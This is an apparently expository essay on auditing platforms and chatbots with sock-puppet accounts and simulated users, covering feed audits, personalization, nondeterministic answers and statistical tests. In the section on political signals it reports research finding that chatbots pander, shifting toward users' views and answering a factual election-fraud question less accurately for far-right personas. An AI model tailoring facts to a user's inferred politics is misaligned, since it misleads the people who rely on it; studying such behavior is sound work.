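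The accounts ran on X for 24 days, starting on Election Day in November 2024, and recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts, or roughly 180 per account. Half of their sessions used the For You feed, which an algorithm ranks, and half used the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. For each account and day, the outcome was a post type's share of the For You feed minus its share of the Following feed.

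Averaged over all personas, the visible traits made little difference. Of the 18 effects estimated, one for each combination of three traits and six types of post, two were significant at the 5 percent level, and neither remained so after correcting for the number of tests. Displaying an older age raised the difference between the feeds for toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and displaying a more urban location lowered it for polarizing posts by 1.6 points.

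An average effect near zero can hide individual effects that cancel out. If an older age gave one persona 3 points more political content and another 3 points less, the average effect would be zero even though age affected both. Morosini and colleagues therefore estimated the effects for each persona separately, which gave 14 × 18 = 252 estimates. Of these, 26 were significant at the 5 percent level, while chance alone would produce about 13. Joint tests for each type of post also rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero.

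This is fairly good evidence that X responded to the traits of some users, but weak evidence about which ones. About half of the 26 estimates could be false alarms, and each comes from comparing 20 accounts with 20 others. The researchers present this part of the analysis as exploratory.

The comparison between the two feeds gave clearer results. Toxic posts made up 3.9 percent of the Following feed and about 5.4 percent of For You, a relative increase of 39.2 percent. Right-leaning posts were 23.3 percent more common in For You, while the share of left-leaning posts did not differ significantly. Ranking could explain these differences, but so could the posts that For You includes from accounts the user does not follow.

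### Whether puppets have to behave like people

Many puppets behave unlike any real user. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) ran more than 12,000 YouTube sessions in which bots let autoplay choose four videos in a row and never clicked, liked, scrolled or searched. Haroon and colleagues' puppets watched only political videos, for exactly 30 seconds each. Real viewers mix news with music and sport, and very few watch much extreme content. In the sample Hosseinmardi and colleagues drew from, only 1.12 percent of viewing histories fell into the far-right group, and even those contained other videos. A recommender trained on real behavior might respond to such puppets in ways it never responds to people.

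Unrealistic bot behavior can be a reasonable choice when the question is narrow. For example, bots that never click isolate the path YouTube takes by default. Haroon and colleagues state that their results apply if users follow the recommendations. Such an audit shows what the system can do to a particular kind of user, but estimating how often this happens also requires data on how people behave.

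Copying real histories makes the puppets behave more like people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also copied how long each person watched and paused, at half the real duration, with limits of 10 minutes for a video and 20 minutes for a pause. The puppets still went through several months of activity in two or three days. The researchers doubt that the faster pace changed the recommendations much but cannot rule it out.

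Morosini and colleagues argue that their AI agents can imitate people imperfectly as long as they follow the same policy in every group and behave realistically enough for the platform to personalize their feeds. For example, if GPT-4o likes too many political posts, it does so whether the account declares an age of 25 or 55, so subtracting one group's results from the other's removes the excess.

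This works if the excess adds the same amount to both sides, but not if the platform's response to age depends on what the account does, as the persona results suggest. An effect measured on agents that like too many political posts may then hold only for users who do the same. The comparison still shows that the platform responds to a trait, but the size of the response may differ for real people.

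Auditors can also check their results against reports from users. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content favoring their own party. This agrees only loosely with the audit, because the survey asked about changes people had noticed over a year, while the audit recorded what new accounts received in their first week. Researchers need human participants to study whether recommendations change political views, because puppets have none. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments of this kind.

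### Repeating the TikTok audits

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tested whether the findings of sock-puppet audits hold over time. They repeated experiments mainly from two earlier studies, a 2022 audit by Boeker and Urman and a 2024 audit by Vombatkere and colleagues. In each experiment, they ran two new accounts at the same time with a single difference between them, such as one account following some creators or watching certain videos for longer. Most accounts went through four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart.

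Several findings did not replicate. In the earlier audits, following a creator changed the feed most, and watching videos for longer mattered less. In 2025, watching had the strongest effect. The earlier audits also found little additional effect once an account watched more than 75 percent of a video. Mosnar and colleagues found only a slight increase when an account watched videos twice, but a strong effect when it watched them four times. Feeds had also become more varied. The hashtags of the videos shown to two accounts that behaved identically were about 10 percent similar on average, compared with the 35 percent that Boeker and Urman reported.

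One result agreed with the earlier study by Vombatkere and colleagues: about 36 percent of recommended videos matched the interests the researchers had given the accounts, within the earlier range of 30 to 50 percent.

The reversal between following and watching may not reflect a change in TikTok's algorithm. After the experiments, the researchers used European data-protection law to request the data TikTok held on their accounts. The watch histories were almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website. The recommender may never have received these actions, in which case the experiments did not test their effect. The measured effects of watching were also small. Watching lowered the similarity between the two accounts' feeds by one or two percentage points.

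The choice of measure also affected the findings. When the researchers measured the proportion of hashtags that two videos shared, feeds from different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. The gap narrowed when they counted two videos as similar if any hashtag matched, even in part. By that measure, similarity was about 65 percent between countries and 80 to 90 percent within the United States.

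Repeating the audits took about nine person-months. The published code for one was incomplete, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. In some of the earlier experiments, accounts had spent less time watching the videos they were supposed to like than watching other videos, which would have signaled the opposite preference to the recommender. About one in four TikTok videos was now an advertisement. TikTok also changed the structure of its web pages several times during the study and banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit there.

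Mosnar and colleagues did not have the original recommendations, so they could not tell whether TikTok's algorithm had changed or only the videos available to it. They published their own code and data so that later researchers can compare new recommendations with theirs.

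## Simulated users of chatbots

A sock puppet on YouTube is defined mainly by the videos it has watched. The auditor chooses them, the platform records them, and a second account can watch the same ones in the same order. A chatbot can draw information about its user from at least five sources, and an auditor can control some of them much more precisely than others.

| Source of information | How an auditor can set it | What remains hidden |
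|---|---|---|
| Current message | Write it with or without facts about the user | What the model infers from the wording |
| Earlier conversation | Hold it first, then ask the test question in the same chat | How much each earlier message affects the answer |
| Stored memory | Chat until the system saves a note, or ask it to remember something | How the system selects and combines notes and past chats |
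| Written profile | Fill in the settings box for facts about the user | How the software presents this text to the model |
| Account data | Choose the declared name and age, the network address and any linked search history | Which of these data reach the model |

The written profile, called "custom instructions" in ChatGPT, is the easiest to control and applies to every conversation. Memory is much harder to control. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tried to give one new ChatGPT account four opinions typical of Republican voters and another the opposite four. They typed the statements up to ten times, but ChatGPT saved none of them to memory.

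Discussing the opinions worked better. In the Democratic account, ChatGPT saved a note about abortion after eight messages, then immediately saved "I support DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion). In the Republican account, it saved nothing after 20 messages against DEI programs and 10 expressing concern about vaccination, so the researchers told it to remember both views.

The two accounts therefore differed in more than their politics. ChatGPT wrote the notes itself, after conversations of different lengths, and a repeat of the procedure would probably produce different notes. Unlike YouTube accounts, which can have identical watch histories, two chatbot accounts that follow the same script can end up with different memories. An auditor can reduce the problem by using the same "remember" commands in every account and keeping a copy of the saved notes. But ChatGPT can also draw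 on past chats, and OpenAI's help pages do not explain how it selects them.

Account data can affect a chatbot's answers even when the user has never typed anything personal. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had real users ask ChatGPT and Gemini for restaurants. Among answers that did not name only chains, 59 percent of ChatGPT's and 81 percent of Gemini's were local to the user. A simulated user run from a data center may therefore get answers meant for someone who lives nearby. Gemini could also use a person's Google search history, which a new account lacks.

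Asking the chatbot is a poor way to check what information it has. ChatGPT told 39 percent of the participants who had entered their name in its settings that it did not have their name. It gave a name for 24 percent of those who had not entered one, and 15 of those 36 names were wrong.

### Eight hundred real users

An auditor needs answers from both simulated and real users to find out whether they get the same ones. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 of Gemini in the United States for *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, turned personalization on, pasted each of 13 questions into a new chat and copied the answers into a survey.

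Nine of the questions each asked for five recommendations, such as films, credit cards or restaurants. Two others came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a test of basic moral judgments. The researchers chose these four test questions because the models' answers to them already varied.

They then sent the same questions to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API. Some of these calls were *stateless*, meaning that the model received the question and no information about a user. The others added one of three kinds of simulated user:

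- A *random history* was a conversation of more than four turns from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
- A *relevant history* also came from WildChat, but from the 100 conversations closest in meaning to the question.
- A *written profile* combined a one-sentence description, such as a mayor who wants better public health services, with five personal statements, such as "I have eight grandchildren."

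One question was "What are some companies I might like?" The stateless API answers included Tesla 93 percent of the time and Patagonia 91 percent. Among real users, 35 percent were recommended Tesla and 37 percent Patagonia. An auditor who used only the API would have reported that almost everyone is recommended each company, when only about a third of users were.

To measure how varied the answers were, the researchers took 100 answers from each group, which gave 500 recommendations per question. One of their three measures was *entropy*:

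H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is item i's share of the 500 recommendations. If all 100 answers list the same five companies, each company has a share of 0.2 and H = ln 5, or 1.61. If no company appears twice, H = ln 500, or 6.21.

On all nine recommendation questions, the real users' answers were more varied than the stateless ones by every measure. They were also more varied than the answers that followed either kind of history. Written profiles tended to produce even more variety than real users did.

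Wang, Ho and Koyejo do not explain this pattern, but a likely reason is that the kinds of simulated user differ in how much relevant personal information they contain. A written profile contains only personal facts, and the model receives them right next to the question. Real accounts often contain much less personal information. In *Personalization in Practice*, 40 percent of the ChatGPT users had no saved memories. The written profiles also combined descriptions and statements at random, so one could describe a serving mayor who is retired. Such odd combinations may lead to unusual recommendations.

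A random history may have little to do with the question. A conversation about a programming error, for example, contains little information about which films its author would enjoy, so the model may answer almost as if it had no history. Relevant histories are closer to the topic, but they all resemble the same question, so they may push the answers in similar directions.

The order was different on the two factual questions, taken from MMLU, where real users' answers varied more than those of all three kinds of simulated user, including the profiles. A further test ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users who had random histories and ten who had written profiles. On 23 percent of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one user with a random history an answer that had not appeared in ten stateless runs. For users with profiles, the figure was 13 percent. A personal description probably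 affects a film recommendation more than an answer about medicine, while a long unrelated conversation can affect either.

Some of these new answers are due to chance. An answer that the model gives one time in ten has about a 23 percent chance of being absent from ten stateless runs but appearing in ten more (0.9^10 × (1 − 0.9^10)). A second batch of ten stateless runs would show how often this happens.

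### What the Tesla gap includes

Personalization may not explain all of the drop from 93 to 35 percent. Real users reached the models through the chat interface, with its hidden instructions, while the simulated users went through the API. No one asked the same question twice or asked the questions in the chat interface from an account with no history, so the study did not measure how much the answers real users get would differ by chance alone.

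When asked the dating-app question through the API, Gemini recommended an app for queer users 39 percent of the time, according to Wang, Beeghly and colleagues. In the chat interface, only 8 of 72 queer participants (11 percent) received such a recommendation. Personalization should make these recommendations more common for queer users than for anonymous requests, so the difference probably comes from the interface. Part of the Tesla gap may have the same cause.

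The participants may not represent all users either. Of the 1,606 people who began the survey, half finished, and some of the others dropped out because they did not want to log in to a chatbot or create an account. The researchers asked for links to some of the chats to check the copied answers. Of the 32 usable links they examined, 27 had the right answer to the right question and four contained earlier conversation, although participants were supposed to start a new chat each time.

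These problems make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but they do not explain its direction well. A fixed hidden instruction might replace Tesla with another company for everyone, but it would not obviously make the answers more varied on all nine questions. Different levels of randomness in the chat interface and the API could, so an audit of this kind should include blank accounts in the chat interface.

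### Varied answers and similar groups

Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, in *Personalization Double Binds*, examined whether the answers differed by race and gender. The paper appears to be a second analysis of the same data, collected in April and May 2025, because the number of users, the 13 questions and the chatbots are the same, though some accounts treat it as a later field study.

The researchers made 22 comparisons they had specified in advance. For each, they measured how far apart the two groups' recommendations were, then shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to see how often chance produced a distance that large. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found few differences. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighborhoods to them, and there was some preliminary evidence that the cards it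 recommended to men had slightly higher fees.

Most other recommendations were similar across groups. When users asked what to cook, ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 who got an answer, and Ethiopian food to four.

This is compatible with the varied answers about companies, because differences between individuals need not follow race or gender. If 35 percent of men and 35 percent of women get Tesla on their lists, the gender gap is zero even though the lists differ within each group. Saved notes, location and chance could all produce individual differences that average out within a group.

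The study could also have missed modest gaps. Each chatbot had 200 male and 200 female users. If about 35 percent of both groups receive a recommendation, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between them is

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.093

or about 9 percentage points. "Minimal personalization by race and gender" is a fair description of large effects on these questions, but it does not exclude a gap of 4 or 5 points in how often a particular company appears.

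The researchers then tried the common shortcut of stating the user's identity in the prompt. When they added "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* every time. With "White" instead, it did so 6 percent of the time. Of the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black, one received that recommendation. The model also recommended *Little Women* to every user described as a woman and to none described as a man.

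The shortcut measures what happens when users mention their race while asking for a film, so it is a misleading estimate of what Black users get when they simply ask for one. The result also supports the explanation for the overly varied written profiles, since both the shortcut and the profiles give the model personal facts directly, which few real accounts do.

### Dialect as a signal

Users who never state their background may still reveal it through the way they write. Harvey and colleagues tested this on Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, by rewriting the same questions in six forms of English with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists. They also produced versions with typing errors, without capital letters or without punctuation, for a total of 720 prompts.

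Leaving out forms of "to be", as speakers of African American English and Singaporean English often do, had a particularly strong effect. For example, "Is this jacket machine washable?" can become "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus gave wrong answers to 6 of 108 questions about specific products (6 percent) when the verb was included. When it was left out, Rufus got 25 of 36 wrong (69 percent) because it searched for other products instead of answering.

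The effect is too large to dismiss as noise, especially since Rufus gave the same answer whenever the researchers repeated a prompt. But the 144 prompts come from few underlying questions, only six if each question appeared in all six forms of English and all four styles. The audit is therefore good evidence that the missing verb worsens Rufus's answers, but weaker evidence that the rate would be 69 percent for shoppers' questions in general.

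Harvey and colleagues state that prompts rewritten by a program can show bias against text in African American English, but that a claim about Black Americans needs prompts written by Black Americans. Real speakers may use a dialect feature less often than the program does, or rephrase the question when Rufus misunderstands it.

Using existing text from real speakers also has problems. Harvey and colleagues examined a dataset that pairs tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English. The paid workers who wrote the standard versions had also made them more formal, and the original contained more swear words in over 10 percent of pairs. A chatbot that responds badly to swearing would then seem to respond badly to the dialect. Asking a language model to do the rewriting isn't a good alternative, because language models exaggerate dialect features.

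### Politics as a signal

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu used accounts with politically opposed personas to test whether ChatGPT changes its answers when it can infer a user's politics. They gave ChatGPT each persona's opinions on guns, abortion, DEI programs and vaccination, through memory in one version and custom instructions in another. They asked eight questions about other subjects and compared the answers with those from an account with no stated opinions.

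The clearest differences are in the content. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT gave the Republican version with custom instructions a suggestion to finish physical border barriers and the Democratic one a suggestion for automatic voter registration. The four opinions covered neither topic, so ChatGPT appears to have generalized from them to a wider political outlook.

The numbers are harder to interpret because two answers for the same persona were no more alike than answers for opposing ones. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu measured similarity using the Jaccard index on the words in each answer. The Republican and Democratic memory versions had an average similarity of 0.24, while the Republican memory version and the Republican custom-instruction version had a similarity of 0.23.

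The researchers asked six of the eight questions only once per version, so most of the comparison has no measure of how much answers vary by chance. The neutral account was more similar to the Democratic versions (0.31 and 0.32) than to the Republican ones (0.25 and 0.26), which the researchers interpret as a sign that ChatGPT leans left. The agreement between the two methods is suggestive, but there are too few answers for a firm conclusion. Each memory persona also had only one account, so a test that OpenAI was running on that account could be mistaken for an effect of the persona's politics.

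Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, used far more conversations. They had a DeepSeek model play five political types, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The simulated user argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines without ever stating its ideology. They ran each combination of type and tone 100 times. Each discussion ended when the simulated user judged that it had persuaded the chatbot or never would, or when it reached a maximum number of turns.

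According to the abstract of *AI Pandering* (2026), the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. The researchers then asked factual questions in the same chat. When they asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave an explicit "no" in about 60 to 70 percent of answers to the far-right persona and in over 85 percent of answers to centrists and liberals. Its answers about the main cause of global warming and the harms of vaccines showed no such pattern.

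The researchers checked the simulated users in two ways that other auditors could copy. First, GPT-4o read the opening messages and identified the topic more than 90 percent of the time, but it often confused neighboring political types. GPT-4o then read the full conversations to check whether the simulated user kept its position, which it did at least 85 percent of the time in most combinations. Without this second check, a simulated user that gradually came to agree with the chatbot could make the chatbot seem to be giving in.

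The results show that political conversations can change a chatbot's later answers to factual questions. Each simulated user was trying to persuade the chatbot, so the results don't show how much of the change was due to the user's inferred identity and how much to the arguments. An auditor could separate the two by adding a condition in which the user presents the same arguments but attributes them to someone else.

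Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit, because DeepSeek expresses political views more clearly and consistently than most people do. They also looked for the effect in 7,674 real political conversations from WildChat, scoring the wording of the user and of ChatGPT from −1 for liberal terms to +1 for conservative terms. A one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in ChatGPT's.

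Repeating a user's political terms is weaker evidence of pandering than it seems. "Illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker" can describe the same person, so a chatbot that repeats the user's term may be adopting the user's framing. But "voter fraud" and "voter suppression", which the researchers also count as conservative and liberal terms, refer to different things. An answer to a question about voter fraud will usually contain the phrase whether or not it agrees with the user.

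### Fictitious voters and teenagers

For some simulated users, the auditor can work out a good answer in advance. In October 2025, shortly before the Dutch general election, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral as voting aids. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) describes a test with 1,500 fictitious voter profiles that asked each chatbot to name the three parties that best matched a profile's policy preferences.

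Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch privacy watchdog, compared the chatbots with two Dutch online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Its press release, *AP warns* (2025), reports that either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in over 56 percent of cases, and in more than 80 percent for one chatbot. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the two parties' shares as 30 and 25 percent.

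These percentages are hard to interpret unless we know how often the two parties were the best match. If they were the best match for half the profiles, 56 percent would be almost correct. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) reports that four other parties hardly ever appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. This is stronger evidence because it would be bad advice under any plausible mix of profiles.

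The test is therefore a convincing measure of accuracy, at least for users who give the chatbot a full list of their positions. It does not test personalization, because the profile is part of the question. Real voters may mention only one or two issues, and the chatbots could do better or worse with those. Checking where Kieskompas and StemWijzer disagree would also be useful, since a chatbot should not lose points for differing from one aid when it agrees with the other. Comparing recommendations can reveal skewed advice but not its cause. TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* reports that the authority blames the way chatbots work and does not claim deliberate bias.

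Tests with teenage personas need a different comparison. In a hypothetical test, an auditor opens an account with a declared age of 13, asks 60 questions about drugs, dieting and self-harm, and finds that 30 of the answers contain dangerous advice. This would show that the system can give such advice to an account with that declared age, but not how often teenagers receive it, because the auditor chose the questions.

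It also would not show whether the declared age made any difference. To find out, the auditor needs to ask the same questions from an adult account. If 30 answers to the adult are also dangerous, the age made no measurable difference on this test. If 50 are, the system protects the younger user to some extent but still gives that user dangerous answers half the time. The auditor also has to use the chat interface, because an API call that only says "I am 13" tests a statement in the message, not the age in the account data.

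### Building and calibrating a simulated user

Data from real users can help an auditor correct simulated users that vary too much or too little. Wang, Ho and Koyejo released their field data for this purpose, but it covers GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. ChatGPT can now draw on whole past conversations as well as saved notes, so an audit of a current system needs a new sample of users. The following procedure combines the useful parts of these studies with the controls they lacked.

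1. Define the estimand and choose a realistic signal. If the question is how a chatbot treats users who write in a dialect, put the dialect in the messages. If it is about declared age, set the age in the account. Add an explicit statement of identity only if the audit is about users who make such statements.

2. Create several accounts for each condition, as well as blank accounts without a history, and run them all through the chat interface at the same time. Give their memories the same number of notes in the same form, and save a copy of what the system actually stored. Repeat each question within every account to measure the noise floor.

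3. Check the simulated users before looking at the results. Ask people or another model to identify the intended trait from the messages, and compare the messages' length, formality and swearing across conditions. In longer conversations, also check that the simulated user keeps its position.

4. Ask a sample of real users to send the same questions during the same weeks. Have each of them ask at least one question twice in separate chats, and check some of the copied answers against links to the original chats.

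5. Adjust the mix of simulated users until their answers resemble those of the real sample. Suppose blank accounts name Tesla 93 percent of the time, accounts with written profiles do so 10 percent of the time, and the real figure is 35 percent. The 10 percent is invented, and the 93 percent assumes that blank accounts behave like stateless API calls. If w is the share of blank accounts, then

   0.93w + 0.10(1 − w) = 0.35

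   which gives w ≈ 0.30. About 30 percent blank accounts and 70 percent profiles would match the real rate.

6. Test this mix on questions that played no part in choosing it. A mix that matches the rate for Tesla may be wrong for films or medical questions. If the audit concerns differences between groups, check those too, for example by comparing the haircuts recommended to simulated men and women with the ones real men and women received. Simulated users can match the overall variety of answers and still exaggerate the effect of gender.

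If the simulated users fail the last test, the auditor can still report that the system responds to the signal under the conditions tested. The auditor would need better simulated users or a larger sample of real ones to estimate how large the effect is for real users or how many it reaches.

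## Answers that vary from run to run

A user who asks a chatbot the same question in two new chats can get two different answers. In search audits, differences between identical accounts were a nuisance, and Hannák and colleagues removed as many as they could before measuring the rest. A chatbot's variation is harder to remove because companies build much of it in on purpose. It also affects users, since two people who ask whether to take out a loan may get different answers. What an audit needs to estimate is therefore usually a probability, such as the chance that the chatbot refuses a request, and a single answer provides very little information about it.

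### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source is random sampling. The model gives each possible next token i a raw score, zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using a setting called *temperature*, T:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose that "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.4 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.69 at 0.5 and to 0.88 at 0.2. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. A random number generator makes the draws, and it repeats the same sequence if it starts from the same value, called a *seed*.

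One different token can change everything after it, especially if the system can use tools. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives the same message three times. It might ask a clarifying question in one run, look up the customer's account in another, and recommend passing the case to a human in the third.

Rounding can also make answers vary. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect a sum. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities on a busy server than on a quiet one.

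Researchers disagree about how this happens. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the rounding differences partly to the order in which a chip's parallel threads do their work. Thinking Machines, an AI company, quotes that explanation in its post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) and argues that it misses the main cause. When a graphics chip repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last digit, and they changed only when the batch size changed.

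The number of users on a server depends on the time of day, so an auditor who tests one condition at noon and the other at midnight may be comparing two batch sizes as well as two kinds of user. Alternating between the conditions avoids this.

Commercial systems show the same instability. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's token probabilities kept fluctuating when researchers repeatedly sent it the single letter "x" over two weeks. The paper adds that successive requests probably go to different chips.

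The system may also send the same question to different models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a user who reaches the limit for a reasoning model may continue with another model. An auditor who repeats a question several hundred times is much more likely to reach that limit than an ordinary user, so the later answers may come from a different model. If the auditor finishes one condition before starting the next, they could mistake the switch for an effect of the condition. Providers also release new models in stages, so two identical accounts can have different models on the same day.

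The topic can also affect which model answers. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who wrote that ChatGPT may switch models mid-chat when the subject is sensitive or emotional, and that this happens "on a per-message basis". Turley added that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked, but with per-message switching, the model that answers that question may not be the one that wrote the answer under test. Ordinary users get the same routing, so an audit of the deployed system should leave it on and record whatever the interface shows about the model.

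Finally, chatbot companies run A/B tests on their users, as search companies do. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* describes these tests as the industry's standard way to catch updates that make a chatbot worse. Its evidence for ChatGPT and Gemini is partly anecdotal, based on online reports from users who had met an obviously different model. More directly, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that the company periodically adjusts the default thinking time of its reasoning models "based on ongoing experiments". In January 2026, one such adjustment also lowered the "Extended" thinking setting by mistake, and OpenAI restored it 25 days later, on February 4.

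Sampling and rounding can vary with every message, while an experiment or staged release often applies to a whole account. Repeating a prompt a hundred times in one account averages out the variation between messages but not the variation between accounts. An auditor needs several accounts in each condition to measure both.

### Why temperature zero does not help

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that people commonly assume that setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed is enough to make results reproducible.

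Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". An auditor who compared the texts word for word would count 80 different answers, even though none of them disagree about where Feynman was born.

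The company then rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The rewritten software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers in a separate test with a smaller model. More importantly for an outside auditor, only the server's operator can install it.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such variation affected accuracy. They ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The most affected model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before it answers. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or fewer than three questions. On a test of 500 mathematics questions, the standard deviation was 1 point.

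The individual answers changed more than these averages suggest, because the two most likely tokens are often almost tied. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent in one run, but "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent in another. Near-ties were common in the reasoning models, and small differences also have more time to grow in their long answers. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones nearly eliminated the variation, but again only the operator can make that change. Hydari and Iqbal likewise conclude that setting a seed usually cannot remove these effects when a company runs the model as a service.

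Even if temperature zero made answers perfectly repeatable, it would change what the audit measures. Suppose an account with a declared age of 25 gets "Yes" 60 percent of the time, and one with a declared age of 55 gets it 90 percent of the time. At temperature zero, both would always get "Yes", and the auditor would find no effect of age. If the probabilities were 51 and 49 percent, the two accounts would always get opposite answers, and the auditor would report a huge effect where there is almost none. ChatGPT's chat window has no temperature setting, so ordinary users get sampled answers. The auditor should keep the settings that users have and repeat the question.

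### How a single control account fails

The search auditors measured the difference between a tested account and a control, then subtracted the difference between the control and its duplicate. With a chatbot, this method can miss a large effect completely.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The control account and its duplicate each give A half the time. The tested account gives A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent. The auditor takes one answer from each account and records how often they disagree:

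- Control and duplicate: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5
- Control and tested account: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

The subtraction gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, although the tested account gets answer A almost twice as often. More repeats would not help, because they would only bring both estimates closer to 0.5.

If the control gives A with probability p and the tested account gives it with probability q, the subtraction equals

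(q − p)(1 − 2p)

When p is 0.5, the second factor is zero, so the result is zero whatever the tested account does. When p is 0.7 and q is 0.9, the result is −0.08, so the tested account appears more similar to the control than the control's duplicate does. The result also depends on which account the auditor duplicates. Duplicating the 90 percent account in the first example would give 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32 instead of zero.

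The method worked for search because identical accounts received nearly identical results. This meant p was close to 1, so 1 − 2p was close to −1 and the subtraction preserved almost all of the difference between p and q. The method also relied on noise being about the same in every account, with personalization adding further differences. Here, the tested account's answers are less noisy than the control's, and this reduction exactly cancels the effect.

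### Comparing answers within both accounts

The repair is to measure the noise in both accounts. Two answers from the tested account disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The auditor doubles the disagreement between the accounts and subtracts the disagreement within each:

2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32

For a question with two possible answers, this equals 2(p − q)², which here is 2 × 0.4². It is zero only when the two accounts have the same probabilities, and it does not depend on which account the auditor calls the control.

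The score is a form of *energy distance*, a general measure of how far apart two sets of random outcomes are:

E = 2 × average d(X, Y) − average d(X, X′) − average d(Y, Y′)

X and X′ are two answers from one condition, Y and Y′ are two answers from the other, and d is the difference between two answers. In the example, d is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match, but d can also take values in between, such as the proportion of companies that two recommendation lists do not share. The score of 0.32 does not mean that 32 percent of answers changed. With only two possible answers, reporting that A rose from 50 to 90 percent is clearer. Energy distance is more useful when there are dozens of possible answers and no single percentage describes the change.

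Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, test which words in a prompt affect the answer. They replace one word with another of similar meaning, sample many answers to both versions of the prompt, and compare the two sets using energy distance. They don't compare just one answer from each version, because any difference could be due to chance.

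An auditor who borrows the paper's method should make a few changes. The paper's formula uses similarities where energy distance needs differences, which reverses the sign of the score. The paper sets out to test whether the two prompts produce the same distribution of answers, but then compares only the average similarity among answers to the original prompt with the average similarity between answers to the two prompts. This is the single-control comparison again, and it would miss the change from 50 to 90 percent. Energy distance, which the paper uses next, would detect that change because it includes the variation among answers to the changed prompt.

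Their averages also include comparisons of each answer with itself, which makes the answers within a set look more alike than they are. If two accounts both give A half the time and the auditor collects 20 answers from each, these self-comparisons raise the expected score from zero to 0.05. Leaving out the self-comparisons removes the bias.

### Testing the score by shuffling

Two sets of answers from identical accounts will still rarely produce a score of exactly zero. A *permutation test* shows how large a score chance alone could produce:

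1. Collect the answers from both conditions and calculate the energy distance.
2. Put all the answers together, shuffle them, and deal them into two new groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the energy distance between the new groups.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 9,999.
5. Count the shuffles that gave a score at least as large as the real one. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1)/(9,999 + 1).

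If the condition makes no difference, the labels "25" and "55" on the answers are arbitrary, and the real grouping should look like any random shuffle of the labels. The test needs no assumption about how the answers are distributed, so it suits free text. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues applied the same principle by shuffling the race and gender labels of real ChatGPT and Gemini users.

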